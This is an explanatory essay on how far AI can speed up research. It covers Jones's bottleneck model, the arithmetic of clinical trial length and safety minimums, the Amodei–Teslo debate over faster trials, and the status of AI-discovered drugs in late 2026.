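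### Where the factor of 2.25 comes from

In the central example, θ is −1, and one third of spending goes to machines and two thirds to staff. Staff account for roughly the same share of research spending in American and OECD statistics.

With θ = −1, P equals A divided by the average of 1/r. That average behaves like a project's total time, which is the sum of the times its tasks take. When a laboratory divides its budget optimally, each task's share of this total equals its share of spending, so the machine tasks account for one third. If machines become infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5, which is Amdahl's ceiling for p = 1/3.

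The laboratory can now spend the freed third of its budget on human tasks, which used to receive only the other two thirds. This pays for 1.5 times as much labour on every remaining task, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

Most of this gain appears even if machines improve by a finite amount. A tenfold improvement multiplies progress by 1.68, and a hundredfold improvement multiplies it by 2.04. In the hundredfold case, the laboratory buys about 14 times as much machine work as before, but spends only 5% of its budget on it instead of 33%.

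As the bottlenecks get stronger, the first factor shrinks towards 1, because speeding up some tasks does little while others hold up the work. The second factor stays at 1.5 whatever the value of θ, because it depends only on how much money the perfect machines have freed. If the slowest task alone determines progress, a perfect machine helps only by freeing money.

Jones also considers a less generous case in which AI performs only half of the machine tasks, since much of the non-staff budget pays for buildings, materials and instruments that no AI can replace. AI then accounts for a sixth of spending, and making it infinitely productive multiplies progress by 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44.

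### When money cannot buy time

A hypothetical drug study lasts 36 months. Machine work, staff work and patient follow-up take 12 months each, and each uses a third of the budget. If perfect machines did their part instantly and at no cost, the study would take 24 months, a speed-up of 1.5. If spending the freed money on the remaining work shortened all of it proportionally, the study would take 16 months, a speed-up of 2.25. But more money can't shorten a 12-month follow-up. The company could at best double its spending on staff and halve the staff work to 6 months, so the study would take 18 months, a speed-up of 2. If all the remaining 24 months were follow-up, the freed money would save no time.

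The company could use the money to run more studies at once. Jones measures progress per dollar, which is closer to throughput than to elapsed time, and by that measure running 50% more studies is a gain. But a patient waiting for a particular drug would not get it any sooner.

Even when more money would speed up a stage, the institution that saves money through automation may not be the one that funds that stage. A laboratory that saves on data analysis does not pay the salaries of an ethics board at another institution, and most journals do not pay their referees. The model instead assumes a single budget that can be moved freely between stages.

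The model also contains only one kind of researcher, equally good at every task. In practice, a statistician whose work AI has taken over cannot quickly switch to doing surgery on mice. The laboratory would have to hire people who can, in competition with every other laboratory that has made the same saving. Jones takes wages as given because research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for researchers in general, but less so for a small group such as veterinary pathologists, whose pay might rise long before their number did.

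### Taking over more of the human work

Jones finds much larger gains when AI also takes over tasks from people than when machines only get better at tasks they already do, because taking over those tasks removes bottlenecks instead of working around them.

With θ = −1 and an infinitely productive AI, the speedup depends only on L, the share of the original spending that went to tasks the AI still doesn't do. Removing the other tasks speeds up progress by a factor of 1/L, and moving their money to the remaining tasks multiplies the speedup by another 1/L. The last column of this table leaves out the second factor, as if extra money didn't speed up any of the remaining tasks.

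| What becomes infinitely productive | L | Speed-up if the freed money helps | Speed-up if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| All machine tasks and half of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 | 3 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 | 15 |

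Jones asks what a tenfold acceleration would require, since the growth rate rose by about that much in the Industrial Revolution. AI would have to take over at least 53% of current human research tasks, and at that threshold it would have to be infinitely productive. If it took over 60%, the machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80% about ten times. Without the second factor, the threshold rises from 53% to 85%. Much of the acceleration in Jones's most optimistic cases therefore depends on money being able to shorten the remaining stages.

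Automating more tasks doesn't speed up progress much on its own either. Suppose machines now do half of all tasks with a third of the budget. If they took over the remaining tasks but were no better on average than they are today, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

Jones considers a question from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, about how much extra intelligence helps once it is plentiful. Under Jones's assumptions, millions of artificial geniuses could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks had to happen outside a computer. Jones expects the largest effects in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics.

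### How strong are the bottlenecks?

These results are sensitive to θ. In the central example, perfect machines would multiply progress by 3.4 instead of 2.25 if θ were −1/2, and by about 1.8 if θ were −2.3, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.3.

The main evidence for a θ near −1 comes from research teams. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) compared citations to papers and patents with the citation records of the people who produced them. They found that a team's impact was usually closer to the record of its weaker members than to that of its strongest, and near the harmonic mean of the members' records. Jones reports that the estimate of θ was below zero in every one of hundreds of fields and about −1 in the median field.

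This is good evidence that researchers in a team depend on one another, but much weaker evidence about machines, because the study varied the people and not the equipment. The differences between colleagues are also small compared with those that AI might produce, such as making statistics a thousand times faster while the rest of the team's work stays at the same speed. θ might not be constant over so wide a range. Jones acknowledges the difference but thinks the same method applies, and proposes experiments that would vary the work put into each task and measure the effect on the result. A later section examines an estimate of substitution from Anthropic's own code output.

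Jones's other argument comes from the history of research tools. A computer takes about a minute to do the matrix calculation for one large regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the naked eye by a similarly enormous factor. If θ were zero or higher, improvements this large in central tasks should have made progress explode, and Jones sees no sign that they did. Jones also cites the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. It solved an important problem, but a drug developer still has to find a compound that works and test it in cells, animals and people.

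The argument is somewhat persuasive for computers, which economists use in a large part of their work. It is weaker for AlphaFold, because automating a narrow task would have a small effect under almost any value of θ. Suppose that working out protein structures took 1% of spending on drug development, and that AI made it a thousand times more productive. Progress would rise by 2% if θ were −1 and by 7% if θ were zero, a difference too small to detect in the record of new drugs.

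A second difficulty, which also applies to computers, is that research may get harder as a field advances, a possibility Jones's model allows for. Steady progress could then mean either that better tools helped little or that they helped a great deal but only just kept up with harder problems. Jones admits that it is hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that the share of American business income paid to computers and related technology peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This fits an elasticity below 1, where total spending on an input falls as it gets cheaper. But the figures cover the whole private business sector, and research could differ.

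### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) and Christopher Tonetti call these bottlenecks weak links. They apply the idea to the production of both goods and ideas, and assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks stronger than in Benjamin Jones's main example. With that elasticity, if AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity and everything else stayed the same, output would rise by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by half, the same factor of 1.5 as before. Their calculation has no second factor because it holds the other inputs fixed.

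Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. In the first future, it would take about 75 years before anyone could tell from the growth rate whether such tasks exist.

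In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are automated. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with his 2024 thought experiment, in which AI that could innovate raised growth to perhaps 10% a year.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because the blogger expects automation to arrive much earlier than Jones does. An estimate of θ can't settle that part of the dispute, which is about how many tasks AI will do and when. Someone could accept that bottlenecks are strong and still expect very fast growth if AI were about to take over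 nearly all tasks.

Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks occur at two levels, within each line of research and across the products and services people need. Speeding up software progress tenfold would do little for lifespans if dementia research went no faster. Smaller gains could still be very valuable. If productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's rather than about 15 times.

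### Reorganising research around new tools

All these calculations use a fixed list of tasks. Critics can reply that researchers change the list when a tool becomes cheap enough, so substitution is easier over decades than within a project already under way.

In genetics, cheaper DNA reading replaced a piece of scarce human judgement. When reading DNA was expensive, researchers who wanted to find the genes behind a disease had to guess which few were worth examining. Once it became cheap, they could scan the whole genome in thousands of patients instead of guessing. A machine that read the same few genes a thousand times faster would have helped very little, because researchers would still have had to guess which genes to read.

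Jones and Tonetti's own model includes part of this reply. The 0.3 figure describes how well one task can substitute for another. When firms can also shift tasks from people to machines, capital replaces labour more easily than that figure suggests. Jones and Tonetti attribute most of the American economy's past growth to this shift. They calculate that if businesses had kept improving their machines since 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

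That figure is uncertain. To measure how much of the economy's work machines had taken over in each decade, Jones and Tonetti had a version of ChatGPT list tasks and date their automation. If the true rate of automation were half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary and covers business in general. Still, its findings make it hard to treat today's division of work between people and machines as permanent.

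Reorganisation also takes time and money. Agrawal and colleagues argue that scientists will need new skills, and laboratories new ways of working, before AI can overcome many of the bottlenecks. Retraining staff leaves a laboratory with less of its savings to spend on other needs, such as cages.

New tools can create human work as well as remove it. According to Benjamin Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall made this point about particle physics in a published discussion of his paper. Computers transformed some of the field's central tasks, yet people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because the new equipment created new tasks. Jones expects AI to create checking work too. If a single error can ruin a project, somebody has to verify the AI's output, unless the AI becomes reliable enough to verify its own work.

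## Why do clinical trials take years, and would better drugs shorten them?

Extra money could not shorten patient follow-up in the hypothetical drug study, and a real drug needs several such studies. Phase I trials look for a safe dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials try to confirm the benefit in many more. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts the median time for the whole sequence at 10 years in 2025.

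In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, and thinks a very good drug could take about a year from start to finish. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo replies that a better drug is more likely to pass its trials but won't get through them any sooner. Judging between them requires knowing which parts of a trial take the most time.

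### Where the time goes

Before a hospital can enrol its first patient in a trial, it has to agree a contract and a budget with the sponsor, get ethics approval and train its staff. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* covers 150 of these start-ups, which took a median of 234 days and ranged from 74 to 657 days. Phase III start-ups took longer (250 days) than Phase I (160 days).

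Contracts can take up most of the time needed to start a trial. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that four American children's hospitals took an average of 64 weeks to get from the company's first contact to the first patient. The budget took 36 weeks and the contract 41, with some overlap. Most of the contract time was presumably spent waiting for replies. The delay comes from hands-on work and queues, not biology. The US National Cancer Institute now sets its investigators a target of 90 days, according to *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials*.

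The next stage is enrolment, which took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. This figure can rise without any given kind of trial recruiting more slowly, because the mix of trials also changes. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) finds that cancer trials, which are slow to fill, enrolled faster than before but made up more of the total.

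Recruitment time is the number of patients a trial needs divided by the number who join each month. If ten hospitals each enrol four patients a month, a trial of 1,000 patients takes 25 months to fill. With forty hospitals it takes just over six months, but the sponsor has to get thirty more hospitals through start-up. Every patient must also have the right disease at the right stage, and a doctor with time to explain the trial. Recruitment speed therefore depends mostly on the capacity of hospitals and doctors, except in rare diseases, where the limit is the number of new patients. Software that searches medical records for eligible patients can help. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development in which AI tools could take months off recruiting patients, monitoring results and interpreting data in cancer trials.

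Treatment and follow-up have a fixed natural duration for whichever outcome the sponsor chooses to measure. Some trials measure every patient after a set period, for example by testing blood sugar after six months. Others continue until enough patients have had an event such as a heart attack or a fracture. Safety rules can also require a minimum duration.

After the last patient visit, staff track down missing entries, correct inconsistencies, lock the database and run the analysis, which usually takes weeks or a few months. AI can speed up this kind of hands-on work most, but saving three months of a ten-year programme shortens it by only 2.5%.

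Some of the ten years fall outside any trial. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that in 2011–2020, Phase I averaged 2.3 years, Phase II 3.6 and Phase III 3.3, plus 1.3 years for regulatory review. The three phases add up to 9.2 years, but the average durations of single trials in the next dataset add up to only 6.4. The gap of nearly three years is approximate because the two sets of figures cover different drugs. It probably exists because some phases contain several trials, and because companies stop between trials to study results, raise money and decide whether to continue. The IQVIA Institute found that the intervals between trials grew by three months in 2025.

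### Durations by phase and disease

*Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers 90,366 trials. The median duration was 7.5 months for Phase I, 23.3 for Phase II and 22.5 for Phase III. These durations generally run from a trial's start to its primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome, so they leave out site start-up and most of the data cleaning. Mean durations, which long trials pull upwards, differ greatly between diseases.

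| Average duration in months | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 39.4 | 45.2 | 58.6 |
| Heart and circulation | 9.0 | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Brain and nervous system | 11.2 | 25.0 | 26.9 |
| Metabolism and hormones | 9.0 | 24.4 | 26.4 |
| Infectious disease | 12.1 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| Vaccines | 16.9 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

A Phase III cancer trial takes about four times as long as a Phase III vaccine trial. Phase III takes longer than Phase II within nearly every disease, but the two phases look equally long overall because cancer trials make up a third of Phase II trials and only a seventh of Phase III trials.

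Cho and colleagues found that trials tend to run longer when they measure survival or have academic or government sponsors. These correlations don't show why. An academic trial, for example, may be slow because it has little money or because academics take on questions that need long follow-up.

### Counting events

The length of many large trials depends largely on the endpoint, which is the outcome the trial measures. Suppose a trial gives half its patients a new drug and half a placebo, and counts heart attacks. The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of heart attacks on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. An HR of 0.8 means the drug lowers the rate by a fifth.

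The størrelse of effect the trial can detect depends on the number of heart attacks, however many patients it has. If nobody in either group has one, researchers learn nothing about whether the drug prevents them. With d₁ heart attacks in one group and d₂ in the other, the natural logarithm of the measured hazard ratio (HR) has a variance of about 1/d₁ + 1/d₂. If the total, D, splits roughly evenly, the variance is about 4/D and the standard error is about 2/√D.

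The sponsor must also choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, in either direction, corresponds to z₁ = 1.96. A 10% risk of missing a real effect, which statisticians call 90% power, corresponds to z₂ = 1.28. To meet both limits, the true effect must lie z₁ + z₂ standard errors away from no effect:

|ln HR| = (z₁ + z₂) × 2/√D

Solving for D gives the number of events the trial needs:

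D = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

At these error rates, a trial needs about 844 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 and about 88 to detect a hazard ratio of 0.5. A trial of a drug that halves the rate of heart attacks therefore needs about a tenth as many events as a trial of a drug that cuts the rate by a fifth.

Suppose the trial has 10,000 patients, half of them on placebo, and 2% of the placebo group have a heart attack each year. With an HR of 0.8, the placebo group has 100 heart attacks a year and the drug group has 80, so the trial takes about 4.7 years to reach the required 844. With an HR of 0.5, the two groups together have 150 a year, and the trial reaches the required 88 in seven months.

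This assumes all 10,000 patients join on the first day. If they join evenly over 16 months, close to the recent industry figure, the average patient joins eight months late. The weaker drug's trial then takes 5.4 years. The stronger drug's trial takes 15 months, more than twice as long as before, and reaches its 88th event before recruitment ends.

The table adds eight months for site start-up, in line with the median above, and an assumed three months for data cleaning and analysis.

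| Stage | What mainly sets its length | Months if HR is 0.8 | Months if HR is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site start-up | Hands-on work and queues | 8 | 8 |
| Recruitment and follow-up | Supply of patients, natural rate of events | 64 | 15 |
| Data cleaning and analysis | Hands-on work | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 75 | 26 |

The stronger drug needs about a tenth as many events, but its trial still takes about a third as long. Recruiting fewer patients could save the sponsor money but not time. If 2,000 patients joined at the same monthly rate, recruitment would end after about three months, but the 88th heart attack would come after about three years.

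Finishing the trial in under a year would take faster institutions as well as a stronger drug. If the sponsor could recruit all 10,000 patients in three months, the 88th event would come after eight and a half months. Start-up and data cleaning would then have to fit into the remaining three and a half.

### Success, speed and size of effect

Amodei argues in the 2024 essay that clinical trials take years because drugs tend to have weak effects. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show that it does more good than harm. Regulators approve treatments and vaccines much faster when they work very well. He cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which were approved in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. His forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years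 could still hold with a delay of about a year per drug, if many drugs were tested at once and each needed only a few attempts.

Teslo is a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster trials. She took up the subject after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in February 2026, and she quotes Amodei as predicting in that interview that trials will take one year. In the published transcript, Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The figure of about a year does appear in the 2024 essay, so her argument still addresses a real claim.

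She objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and most AI work in biology aims to lower that share. But the time it takes to recruit 1,000 patients, satisfy a regulator and ship refrigerated vials to hospitals in several states doesn't depend on how confident anyone is in the drug. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a promising molecule, which AI may make much easier, from proving that it works in patients, which AI does little to speed up.

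The formula supports Teslo on confidence, because it has no term for the probability that the drug works. If AI raised that probability from 10% to 90% without making the drugs any stronger, a trial designed to detect an HR of 0.8 would still need 844 events. Patients as a group would gain because fewer drugs would fail, as in the invented 12-year programme, but a successful drug would take as long as before.

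But the formula also includes the size of the drug's effect, which Teslo's two variables leave out. Amodei's argument is mostly about effect size. A drug that halves the rate of heart attacks is both more likely to pass and quicker to test than one that prevents a fifth of them. So Teslo and Amodei are partly discussing different improvements, and AI could deliver either one without the other. For example, a system that was very good at spotting drugs that would fail could leave the average strength of the remaining drugs almost unchanged.

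A company sets the size of a trial before it knows how well the drug works, and a cautious company will plan for a modest effect. As Teslo notes, it can look at the data partway through and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming. The section after next discusses the limits of such designs.

### Have stronger drugs gone faster?

The FDA grants breakthrough status to drugs for serious conditions when early results in patients suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments, so these drugs offer a rough test of Amodei's idea. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* examines 340 drugs that the agency approved between 2015 and 2022. Those with breakthrough status spent a median of 5.2 years in clinical development, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no expedited programme.

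Two years is a substantial saving, but larger effects don't account for all of it. Drugs with breakthrough status also get closer advice from the regulator and treat a different mix of diseases. The differences between expedited and ordinary drugs were consistently significant only in cancer and blood diseases and in a mixed "other" category. A drug with a larger effect than any of these might save more time, but these drugs already looked unusually good and still took more than five years.

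Some drugs have gone much faster than the median. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, finds a median of 7.2 years, but the cancer drug adagrasib took 2.9. The range is wider in infectious disease, where *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median of 7.3 years for medicines registered in Europe over a decade. Two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, and the antibiotic oritavancin took more than 18 years, during which its makers had to adjust the manufacturing process several times.

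The BioNTech-Pfizer vaccine had nearly ideal conditions for a fast trial. It prevented about 95% of cases, the disease was spreading quickly, and the companies recruited more than 40,000 people within months. They announced on November 9, 2020 that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, but had to wait for safety data before applying for emergency authorisation on November 20. The FDA wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their second dose. That dose came three weeks after the first, so the trial would have needed nearly three months even if everybody had received their first dose on the first day. Finishing in the two months that Amodei considers sufficient would therefore have required a shorter safety follow-up as well as less bureaucracy.

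### Diseases that develop slowly

A trial can show that a drug prevents damage only after untreated people have suffered that damage. If 1% of healthy older people develop dementia each year, a one-year trial with 500 people on the drug and 500 on placebo would have about five cases in the placebo group. Even if the drug prevented every case, the result would be five cases against none. Five cases would all fall in the same group by chance 1 time in 16, or about 6%, so the result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

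The sponsor could recruit 10,000 people or choose people at higher risk, but neither helps much when the process being treated takes decades. Teslo gives ageing as the extreme case, since a trial would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a drug lengthens healthy life. Amodei agrees that drugs against ageing need a faster way to tell whether they work. He hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing that would serve as surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

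The benefit of a drug that reverses damage could be clear within months. A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press imagines a drug for a chronic disease that makes every patient healthy, by every available measure, within a few months. The reader points out that nobody would need 15 years of studies to see that it worked. If dementia patients regained their memories in three months, a small trial could show it in that time, because hardly anyone recovers from dementia without treatment. The trial still couldn't show whether the recovery lasts or whether the drug does harm in its third year of use.

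So AI that produced cures would shorten trials far more than AI that produced equally powerful preventive drugs.

### The case of osteoporosis

Teslo uses osteoporosis, which weakens bones mostly in women after menopause, to show what happens when drugs become predictable but trials stay long. The disease has an unusually good animal model in rats whose ovaries have been removed, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. How a drug works in these rats reliably predicts how it works in people. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase III trials, compared with an average of 57.8% across diseases.

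Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo attributes this to the trial endpoint, which is fractures. Even women at high risk seldom break a bone in a given year, and their risk depends on falls, age and other illnesses as well as bone strength. Phase III trials therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

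These figures are consistent with the event formula. If 2% of the comparison group have a fracture each year, a trial of 10,000 people over three years has just enough events to detect an HR of about 0.75. The number of events needed also depends on which type of fracture the trial counts. In its main trial, the osteoporosis drug denosumab reduced new spinal fractures by 68% and hip fractures by 40%. By the formula, a sponsor would need about 32 spinal fractures to detect the first effect and 161 of the much rarer hip fractures to detect the second.

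Trials of new drugs take longer when existing treatments work well. Teslo describes trials that compare a new drug with standard care, which for many patients already includes an effective drug. Suppose standard care has cut the yearly fracture rate from 2% to 1%, and a new drug halves it again. The trial still needs 88 fractures, but 10,000 patients now have only 75 a year instead of 150, so it takes 14 months instead of seven, again ignoring recruitment.

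The case is strong evidence that a high success rate doesn't shorten trials. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, because osteoporosis drugs often succeed in trials but fall short of preventing nearly all fractures. Besides trial cost, investors may have left because doctors can prescribe cheap generic drugs that work fairly well, which limits what a company can charge for a new one.

Teslo's wider point is that slow trials steer money away from some diseases. As further support, she cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner would raise investment in it by 7 to 23%. Even if AI supplied good candidates for every disease, companies would still have a reason to start with those whose trials reach their endpoints quickly.

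### Minimum exposure for safety

Trials must also show how often a drug does harm. An international guideline known as ICH E1 sets out how many people should take a drug before approval, and for how long, if doctors will prescribe it for more than six months for a condition that is not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) gives the numbers:

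- about 1,500 people in total, including those who take it only briefly
- 300 to 600 people for six months
- at least 100 people for a year

If a drug caused a serious side effect in 3% of patients within a year, the chance that none of 100 patients would have it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A year without a case among 100 patients therefore gives reasonable assurance that the true rate is no higher than 3%. That is a weak guarantee for a drug that millions might take, and under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

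None of these calculations includes the drug's benefit. If a fifth of untreated patients with a disease have a flare-up each year, following about 600 patients for a year would be enough to show that a drug halves the rate, and only 300 of them would take it. The company would still need many more people on the drug to reach 1,500.

Under the guideline, a company may need more safety data when a drug's benefit is small or uncertain, so a strong drug avoids some extra demands. Regulators may also want a larger or longer study if animal tests or related drugs give reason to expect harms that appear late, and may accept a smaller one if the disease is rare.

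The year of treatment sets a minimum length for the trial but doesn't always make it longer. In the heart-attack example with an HR of 0.5, the first 100 people on the drug join within two weeks and complete their year before the 88th event. The minimum matters for drugs whose benefit appears within weeks. A company can usually apply for approval with six months of data, but the United States and Japan require the one-year data before they approve the drug, while Europe lets the company submit them after approval. For drugs with priority status in the United States, the first application must include the one-year data, even though these are the drugs the regulator most wants to speed up.

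Regulators could lower these minimums, and Amodei told Patel that drugs with clear safety and efficacy may not need all the rules designed for drugs that barely work. The guideline already exempts drugs for life-threatening conditions. But the one-year minimum is only partly a regulatory choice, because some side effects take months to appear. If a side effect takes ten months to appear, a shorter trial would miss it, and it would first be seen in patients who take the drug after approval.

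### Trials that teach

In her last argument, about where very good drugs would come from, Teslo distinguishes between two functions of trials. Large Phase III trials mainly confirm that a drug works under defined conditions. Early trials are smaller, and researchers run them mainly to learn what a drug does in the human body and how the disease responds. They can then use what they learn to change the next trial.

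AI systems in drug development learn mostly from cells and animals, which represent human biology imperfectly. To predict human results with such near certainty that confirming trials might seem a formality, they would need far more data from people, and those data come from trials. Better drugs would then depend on faster trials, as well as the other way round. Another essay from Asimov Press likewise argues that more early trials produce the data from which researchers develop better ideas for drugs, in response to critics who think easier trials would only expose more patients to bad drugs.

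How much clinical trials slow progress depends on how many rounds of human testing AI needs. At the median Phase I length of 7.5 months, three rounds in sequence take just under two years, and ten take more than six. Amodei expects "a few tries" to be enough, and better animal and cell models, or even simulations, to reduce the number further. Researchers would have to check those models against results in people before relying on them, so at least some of the slow rounds would come at the beginning.

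## Has faster AI drug discovery brought medicines to patients sooner?

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is the closest to approval. The FDA accepted its application for priority review in September, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the decision in mid-March 2027. AI has shortened the search for drug candidates, but the time saved is usually small compared with the years of development that follow.

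### The record in late 2026

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a study by analysts at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), counted 75 drugs and vaccines from biotechnology companies founded around AI that had entered human trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials at the end of 2023. Later totals differ. IntuitionLabs estimates more than 173 programmes, but also cites an analysis in which eight candidates had completed Phase II and made up 6.8% of the total, which implies about 118. Any split by phase is therefore approximate, though most candidates are clearly in Phase I or II.

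Santoro (2026) calls 2026 the first year in which a meaningful cohort of AI drugs reaches Phase III. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, lists two Phase III drugs behind zasocitinib. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for a lung-scarring disease, entered Phase III in September. GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, entered around January. Each of its two trials needs 786 people, so enrolment should last into 2028. Isomorphic Labs, the company built on AlphaFold, had not yet tested a drug in people when MedCity News reported its plans to start a first human trial at the end of 2026.

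Several candidates have failed:

- Exscientia and its Japanese partner dropped DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, after Phase I.
- BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed in Phase IIa in 2023.
- Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, notes.
- Schrödinger halted SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.
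- Recursion found that its drug for a neurovascular condition was safe but had little evidence of benefit. Rogelberg (2025), in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, reports that the company shelved three drugs the following May, partly to cut costs.

None of this is unusual, since most drugs fail in trials.

### Which drugs count

AI can help choose the protein a drug should act on, design the molecule, or predict how it will behave in the body, but there is no agreement on how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered". Insilico says it used generative AI both to find rentosertib's target and to design the molecule. Zasocitinib acts on TYK2, a protein that was already a well-known target. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics-based simulation and machine learning. Nimbus's head of research told PharmaVoice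 that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". IntuitionLabs calls rentosertib the furthest-advanced case, although zasocitinib has already been submitted to the regulator.

A looser definition that included new uses for existing drugs would change the answer about approval. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used their software to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The FDA gave that use emergency authorisation nine months later and full approval in 2022. This may be the best example of AI getting a medicine to patients sooner, but it was quick largely because the drug was already on sale, with known doses and side effects. Doctors were also trying other anti-inflammatory drugs at the time, so someone might soon have tested baricitinib without the software.

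### Rentosertib from start to finish

Insilico took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a molecule ready for formal safety tests. The table lists the drug's later stages. Past dates come from the company's announcements, and the last two rows are forecasts.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Search for target and molecule | August 2019 – February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal and safety tests | February – November 2021 | 9 |
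| First human doses and Phase I | November 2021 – June 2023 | 19 |
| Phase IIa, to first results | June 2023 – November 2024 | 17 |
| Interval before Phase III | November 2024 – September 2026 | 22 |
| Phase III, to main results | September 2026 – October 2029 | 37 |
| Application and review | October 2029 – September 2030 | 11 |
| Total | | 133 |

A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III. The trial registry lists October 2029 for the main results, so only the later end of that range is realistic, and the table uses that end.

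How much time AI saved depends on how long the search would otherwise have taken. William Blair's *How AI Is and Isnt Rewriting the Life of a Drug*, a podcast from an investment bank, says AI has at times cut the path from idea to candidate from more than five years to 12–18 months. If rentosertib's search would have taken five years without AI, AI saved 42 months of a 175-month total, or 24%, making the whole process 1.3 times as fast. Insilico's own estimate of the usual search time is two and a half to four years. At two and a half years, the saving is 12 months out of 145, or 8%.

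Even if the search had taken no time, rentosertib would still take more than nine and a half years. More time passed between the Phase IIa results and the first Phase III patient than the whole search took. Phase IIa took 17 months, although each of its 71 patients was treated for only 12 weeks. Patients' lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. These results were encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 patients, so Insilico needed a much larger trial. Phase III will treat about 320 people for a year.

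### Zasocitinib and its older rival

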